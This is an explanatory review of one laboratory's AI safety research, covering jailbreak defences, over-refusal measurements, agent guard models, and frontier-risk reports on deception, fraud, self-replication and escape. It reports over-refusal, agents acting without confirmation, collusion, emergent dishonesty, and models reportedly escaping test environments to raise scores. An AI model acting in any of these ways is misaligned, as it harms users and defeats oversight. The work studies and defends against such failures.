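Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed *X-Boundary* mainly to solve over-refusal. They compared four existing defences against multi-turn jailbreaks and found that all of them made models refuse more harmless questions, such as one about how methamphetamine harms the body. After training with these defences, the models' representations of some harmless but sensitive exchanges were mixed in with those of harmful ones.

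X-Boundary fine-tunes the model to pull the two groups apart. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has three terms:

separate = average of max(0, cos(refusal now, borderline-safe answer before))

erase = average of max(0, cos(harmful answer now, same answer before))

retain = average distance between safe text now and the same text before

total loss = c_s × separate + c_e × erase + c_r × retain

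"Now" refers to representations during training, and "before" to those in the original model. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The "erase" term therefore turns the representations of harmful answers away from their old directions, while the "retain" term holds safe ones in place. The "separate" term moves refusals away from borderline-safe answers. It uses refusals because the researchers expect most harmful representations to end up among them. Training applies separation and erasure together from the start, then gradually shifts the emphasis to retention.

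The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns are attack success rates for different multi-turn jailbreaks, and the last is the average over-refusal rate on four tests. Circuit breaking is an earlier defence that also alters harmful representations.

| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.4% |
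| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 37.2% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 14.8% |

X-Boundary's reported cut of about 20% in over-refusal is measured in percentage points against circuit breaking. Compared with the original model, X-Boundary increased over-refusal by about five points. On the hardest of the four tests, the rate rose from 13.7% to 28.7%. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding changed little.

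Lu and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. With harmful examples but no borderline-safe ones, average over-refusal was 31.0%. Adding borderline-safe examples to the retain term lowered it to 19.4%, and adding the separate term lowered it to 11.9%. Attack success rose slightly, from 15.5% to 17.5% for ActorAttack. This is good evidence that the separate term reduces over-refusal, but the borderline-safe examples reduced it more.

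Two of the tests were relatively easy for X-Boundary. Its borderline-safe examples came from the same source as one of the over-refusal tests, though the researchers removed overlapping questions. Its multi-turn training data came from Ren's study of multi-turn jailbreaks, which also introduced ActorAttack. The defence was less effective on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where it reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 34%.

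### AgentDoG: diagnosing an agent's mistakes

X-Boundary changes the model that answers, while a guard model for agents leaves that model unchanged and checks the whole trajectory. Guard models for chatbots often miss a dangerous action when it comes several steps before a harmless final message.

In *AgentDoG*, Liu, Qihan Ren and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to decide whether an agent's trajectory is unsafe and, if it is, to give it three labels. The labels identify the source of the risk (8 categories), the way the agent failed (14) and the real-world harm (10). In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name, guesses the user means a coworker, and sends the money. The source is the agent's own reasoning, the failure is acting without confirmation, and the harm is financial.

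Language models wrote the training data, which began as more than 100,000 trajectories built around chosen combinations of labels and using about 10,000 tools. Automatic checks discarded nearly half, and the researchers fine-tuned three small open models on the rest. They tested these models on ATBench, a set of 500 trajectories from the same generating process but with different tools. Four language models labelled the test trajectories, and people reviewed every case where the four disagreed about safety.

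The 4-billion-parameter version judged 92.8% of the trajectories correctly. It named the right source for 82.0% of the unsafe ones, the right harm for 58.4% and the right failure for only 32.4%. GPT-5.2 did much worse on all three labels, but it had no training in these categories.

A newer ATBench with 1,000 trajectories was much harder for AgentDoG. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which Liu and Shao co-led, gives these accuracy figures:

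| Model | First ATBench | Newer ATBench |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.0 (4B) | 92.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 73.7% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) | – | 72.4% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B, unified) | – | 78.4% |

On the newer set, the original AgentDoG caught 88.9% of unsafe trajectories, but its precision implies it also flagged about 60% of the safe ones. The first set probably resembled AgentDoG's training data too closely. GPT-5.2's score on the first set may also be inflated, since it was one of the four models that labelled that set.

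Version 1.5 was trained on far less data. The developers calculated how training on each example would shift the model towards recognising risks, and kept about 1,000 of the most useful. GPT-5.4 wrote explanations for the model to imitate. The version that assigns the three labels then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct label separately. The unified version, which learned both tasks together, had the best accuracy but flagged about 19% of safe trajectories as unsafe. Naming the failure remained difficult, and even the best version got only 27.5% of these labels right.

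The developers also tested version 1.5 on a working agent by having it check the trajectory before the agent sent its final reply. In the largest test, version 1.5 cut unsafe replies from 109 of 260 to 70, while two ordinary guard models prevented none. In a smaller test, it cut them from 33 of 35 to 15, and Meta's Llama Guard cut them to 14. These tests included only harms that blocking the reply could prevent, and the results don't show how often version 1.5 blocked safe replies.

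Using AgentDoG 1.5 to select training data for a small agent had a more serious drawback. The agent's harm score on one test fell from 57.5% to 20.3%, but its completion rate for ordinary tasks on another fell from 77.2% to 42.5%. Most of that loss probably came from the ordinary tool-use data in the mix, since training on that data alone lowered the completion rate to 36.1%. Further reinforcement learning raised that rate only to 53.0%.

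AgentDoG's labels are judgments about causes and don't prove them. The first version also has a tool for finding the step that led to an action by measuring how much each step raises the action's probability. In the published examples, the probabilities come from AgentDoG, not the agent that acted, so they show what made the action predictable to AgentDoG, which may differ from what caused it. The published evidence for the tool is three worked examples.

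### Checking each action

AgentDoG 1.5 reads the trajectory just before the agent's final reply, partly because checking every tool call would slow the agent down. A guard that acts this late can't undo a payment or restore a deleted file. The group's other approach is to accept some delay and judge each action before it happens. *ToolSafe* (2026) introduced a guard model that does this and compared it with AGrail, a guard that is itself an agent. AGrail was less accurate and took about eight times as long per check.

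*StepGuard* (2026) shows that judging whole trajectories and judging single actions are partly different skills. AgentDoG's training made a small Qwen model better at judging trajectories but worse at judging actions. The 4-billion-parameter StepGuard model did well at both, with 83.0% accuracy on trajectories and 84.8% on actions. Its average F1 score on actions, 84.1%, was the highest of the agent guards compared.

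Errors add up when a guard checks every action. If StepGuard were wrong about 15.2% of actions and its mistakes were independent, it would make at least one mistake in 77% of nine-step tasks. Everyday actions are probably easier to judge than benchmark cases, and mistakes tend to cluster, so the real figure should be lower. But an agent that performs hundreds of actions a day would need a much more accurate guard to avoid frequent interruptions.

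## Agent risks, frontier risk reports and the group's influence

AgentDoG and StepGuard check one agent at a time, but agents that work together can also lead one another to behave harmfully. The group first studied this in PsySafe, its 2024 paper on "dark" personality traits. Zaibin Zhang and colleagues added descriptions of these traits to agents' prompts and had the agents work together on harmful tasks. They recorded what the agents did and gave them a psychological questionnaire written for people.

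The agents often behaved dangerously as a group, and those with darker questionnaire scores tended to behave worse. Because the traits came from the prompt, the questionnaire partly measured how well each agent had followed its instructions. PsySafe is therefore better evidence about how bad instructions spread than about whether agents have lasting personalities. Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences, a "doctor" agent that counselled the others and a "police" agent that watched the conversation.

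### Fraud, self-evolution and dishonesty

Three later studies fed into the laboratory's reports on frontier risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

In *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), Ren, Zheng and colleagues simulated a social platform where some agents tried to defraud the rest. Their benchmark covers 28 kinds of online fraud and follows each from the first public post to a private conversation and a request for money. The researchers varied how long the agents talked and how active they were, and examined where cooperation between the fraudsters broke down.

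They also tested three defences: warnings on suspicious posts and messages, a model that looks for malicious agents and blocks them, and sharing information about scams among potential victims. The malicious agents sometimes adapted to these measures. The victims were also language models, so the success rates measure how easily one model deceives another. People may be more or less suspicious than these models.

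*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren and colleagues, 2025) is about agents becoming less safe as they update their own models, memory, tools or workflows, which the group calls "misevolution". This can happen without an attacker. For example, a customer service agent might store records of past conversations, find that refunds earned high ratings, and start offering refunds that nobody requested.

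In one experiment, after a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B accumulated memories of earlier work, its refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. About a quarter of the requests therefore led to a failed attempt. The rise in successful attacks is the better measure of immediate harm, but a more capable agent with the same memories might succeed more often.

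Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally*, Xuhao Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this effect extends to dishonesty. One of their tests compares a model's answer when asked neutrally with its answer under pressure to lie, to distinguish lying from not knowing the answer.

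It did extend to dishonesty. When bad examples made up 1% of the data for an ordinary fine-tuning task, a share a developer could easily overlook, honest behaviour fell by over 20%. In a simulation where the model learned from its conversations with users, it became more dishonest when only 10% of the users were biased. These experiments used small open models, and larger ones may react differently.

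### Yellow lines and red lines

The laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. The framework sets out how a developer should identify severe risks and decide what to do about them. It analyses each threat in three parts, abbreviated E-T-C:

- The deployment environment is where and how people use the model, including its tools, its users and the available oversight.
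- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a criminal or the model itself.
- The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

For example, a model that can write working attack code is more dangerous with open internet access than on an isolated test machine, even though its capability is the same.

The red line marks an unacceptable outcome. The yellow line is an early warning, a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, development or deployment should stop until the developer has reduced the risk.

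The two lines fit the laboratory's AI-45° Law, which Chao Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024. On a graph of safety against capability, equal progress in both gives a line at 45 degrees. The "law" is a goal that AI development might not follow, and the angle is figurative because safety and capability have no common unit.

The laboratory released SafeWork-R1 in July 2025 to try to show that the goal is achievable. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open multimodal model, and used reinforcement learning with automatic checkers for safety, values and knowledge. They reported an average improvement of 46.54% over the original model on safety benchmarks with no loss of general ability. This result from one model doesn't show that safety will keep up as models become much more capable.

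### The two risk reports

Version 1.0 of the risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), was a laboratory-wide project that applied the framework to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 under the same title and belongs more clearly to the group. Dongrui Liu, Yi Yu and Jie Zhang led it, and Jing Shao and Xia Hu were its corresponding authors. It tested 13 models available by 31 January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Eight of the 13 came from Chinese developers.

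| Risk area | Version 1.0, July 2025 | Version 1.5, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents solved easy and medium tasks but failed those needing long planning |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | New reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones |
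| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | 1–5% of bad training data was enough to spread dishonesty |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Unsafe habits from memory and tools persisted despite reminders |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | New test in which the agent faces repeated termination |
| Collusion | No zone assigned | No update |

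In version 1.0, no model crossed a red line in any of the six areas that Chen and colleagues rated by zone. They gave collusion no zone because they considered it a systemic risk, which depends on more than what a single model can do. They also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

The green result for uncontrolled AI research came from a narrow test for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to pursue its developers' goal while secretly pursuing another. A model could pass this test and still be very good at AI research. Version 1.5 broadened this chapter with the group's work on misevolution and added emergent misalignment to the deception chapter. By contrast, the report covered fraud first, in a chapter of version 1.0 in July 2025, four months before Ren's separate paper.

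Version 1.5 also examines whether OpenClaw, an open-source agent, picks up unsafe behaviour from other agents' posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Liu and colleagues found no clear sign of this and concluded that taking part "may not lead to degradation of safety performance".

The other main addition was a set of mitigations, with mixed results. For cyber offence, one AI team repeatedly attacks a system while another repairs it, which raised the rate of successful repairs. For persuasion, extra training reduced the shift in a model's opinions by up to 62.36% without harming its general abilities. This makes models harder to persuade but doesn't protect people from being persuaded by models, the main concern in version 1.0.

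The remaining mitigations were weaker. Removing some of the bad training data made models only slightly more honest, so Liu and colleagues recommend keeping such data to a strict minimum from the start. Safety reminders in the prompt protected self-evolving agents only superficially.

The abstract of version 1.5 assigns no zones, so the table can't show whether any model moved from green to yellow between the reports. The results are also becoming outdated. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, that length would have grown about 2.7-fold between the end of their tests and early December 2026.

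Later events suggest that the early warnings were justified, especially for cyber offence. In September 2026, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which describes models that escaped test environments and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. In August, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform, which is separate from the laboratory's reports, had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

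### Shao's remarks in September 2026

Shao presented figures from several of these projects at a forum on frontier AI and governance, Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026) reported for the business news outlet Yicai. Computer-use agents that encountered a risky link during a task fell for it 50% to 80% of the time, and still did so 20% to 50% of the time with safety guardrails. The first range is broadly in line with the group's RiOSWorld results.

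For household robots, Shao described more than 160 indoor scenes and over 300 common risks, and gave a failure rate of about 40%. The scenes sound like those in IS-Bench, but in its published results even the best model finished fewer than half of the tasks safely when given a general safety reminder. Shao may have used newer models or a different measure, or the article may have confused success with failure. She added that some models recognised a danger in their written reasoning but still didn't act safely.

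Shao said that models had more success at fraud when they were more capable and had longer, deeper conversations. Another experiment used Kubernetes, software that divides a cluster of computers among many programs. In that experiment, weaker open models took more resources than Claude because they were "not smart enough". More capable models may therefore cause fewer accidents but be more dangerous in the hands of a criminal, and a single safety score could hide both changes.

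Shao also warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Without strong safety constraints, a model might lose its original alignment after a few rounds. In her example, a model that could at first send files only to a private drive later posts them to a public one.

Zhang Jie (张杰), another researcher at the laboratory, argued at the same forum that risk should be measured by attacking systems with their defences in place, and that by this measure the risk from models is relatively low. This is a fair objection to tests of unprotected agents, including many of the group's. But the 20% to 50% failure rate in Shao's figures for agents with guardrails is not low, so Zhang's conclusion depends on much better defences than those.

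### Problems with the thresholds

Concordia AI has itself identified a gap in the framework, which had reached version 2.0 by 2026. Many of its procedures assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model, but these controls don't work once anyone can download the model's weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Users can also remove the model's safeguards by further training.

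Seven of the 13 models tested in version 1.5 have open weights. Once these models are released, "controlled deployment" in the yellow zone has little meaning, and suspending deployment in the red zone would not affect copies already downloaded.

Tse and colleagues keep the yellow and red lines but recommend more cautious triggers before an open release. They also add societal resilience, or how well society can absorb the harm, as a fourth part of the E-T-C analysis. They co-wrote this companion framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes those worse.

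A more basic problem is that any threshold depends on a limited set of tests. Cao Yixin (曹艺馨) of Fudan University told the forum that a model's abilities form a continuous surface, while an evaluation samples only a few points on it. Cao argued that adding more datasets no longer reveals the whole surface, and that a self-improving model may become good at exactly the points evaluators check. Cao was speaking about evaluation in general, but the point applies to both risk reports, where a green result means that the tests found no warning sign, which doesn't show that the model is safe.

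### Influence in China and abroad

The evidence for the group's influence is strongest within research. Its two ACL awards show that reviewers valued the work, and a later paper on model fingerprints re-ran REEF for comparison with its own method. The group also has lasting ties to universities. For example, Xuanjing Huang of Fudan University co-wrote both VLSBench and the dishonesty study. But shared authorship is weaker evidence of influence than outside researchers using the group's work, because much of it results from joint supervision and the laboratory's student placements.

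Shao has some international standing of her own. She was one of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries to a statement of AI safety research priorities that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Xia Hu also contributed, and Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, sat on the steering committee. Their participation shows that the organisers wanted the laboratory's views, but not that any of the group's results shaped the priorities.

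Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed version 1.0 of the risk report in the newsletter *Import AI* as a sign that Chinese researchers worry about the same risks as Western ones. On a Tsinghua University publications page, Zhou describes the report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", without naming any. Because Zhou is also one of the report's authors, this is weak evidence that anyone abroad uses the report to make decisions.

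The companion framework for open models is the clearest case of adoption, because a major developer helped write it. But Concordia AI was extending its own earlier work, and the credit belongs more to Concordia and the laboratory than to Shao's group.

The laboratory also has a visible role in Chinese policy. In July 2025 it joined the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Tsinghua University and others in releasing national AI safety commitments, which included guarding against frontier risks (Wang 汪, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*).

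Any influence the group has had on official standards is harder to trace. TC260's governance framework and the framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI are separate documents, although both have a version 2.0. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the acknowledgements in TC260's version 2.0 included leading research labs as well as government-linked technical bodies. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, praised that version in a commentary on the internet regulator's website. Wang is not one of Shao's regular co-authors.

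According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre under the internet regulator drafted version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with research institutes and companies that the article doesn't name. It covers several of the group's subjects, including corrupted agent memory, poisoned tools, household and industrial robots, and failures that spread through groups of machines. Many other researchers were also working on these problems by 2026, so the overlap doesn't establish that TC260 drew on the group's papers.

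Some of the best-known safety researchers in Beijing have a more direct role in governance than Shao's group. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Renmin University, co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It compares how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators such as incident reporting and safety evaluation. Shao's group tests models and agents directly, and is closer in approach to Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, which develops alignment methods and datasets.

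Yang contributed to the conference's report, as did Yu Qiao, whom it lists under the Shanghai Innovation Institute. The report lists no one under Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory may still have influence in Beijing, but Wang's commentary and the laboratory's part in the national commitments are better evidence of that than anything with Shao's name on it.
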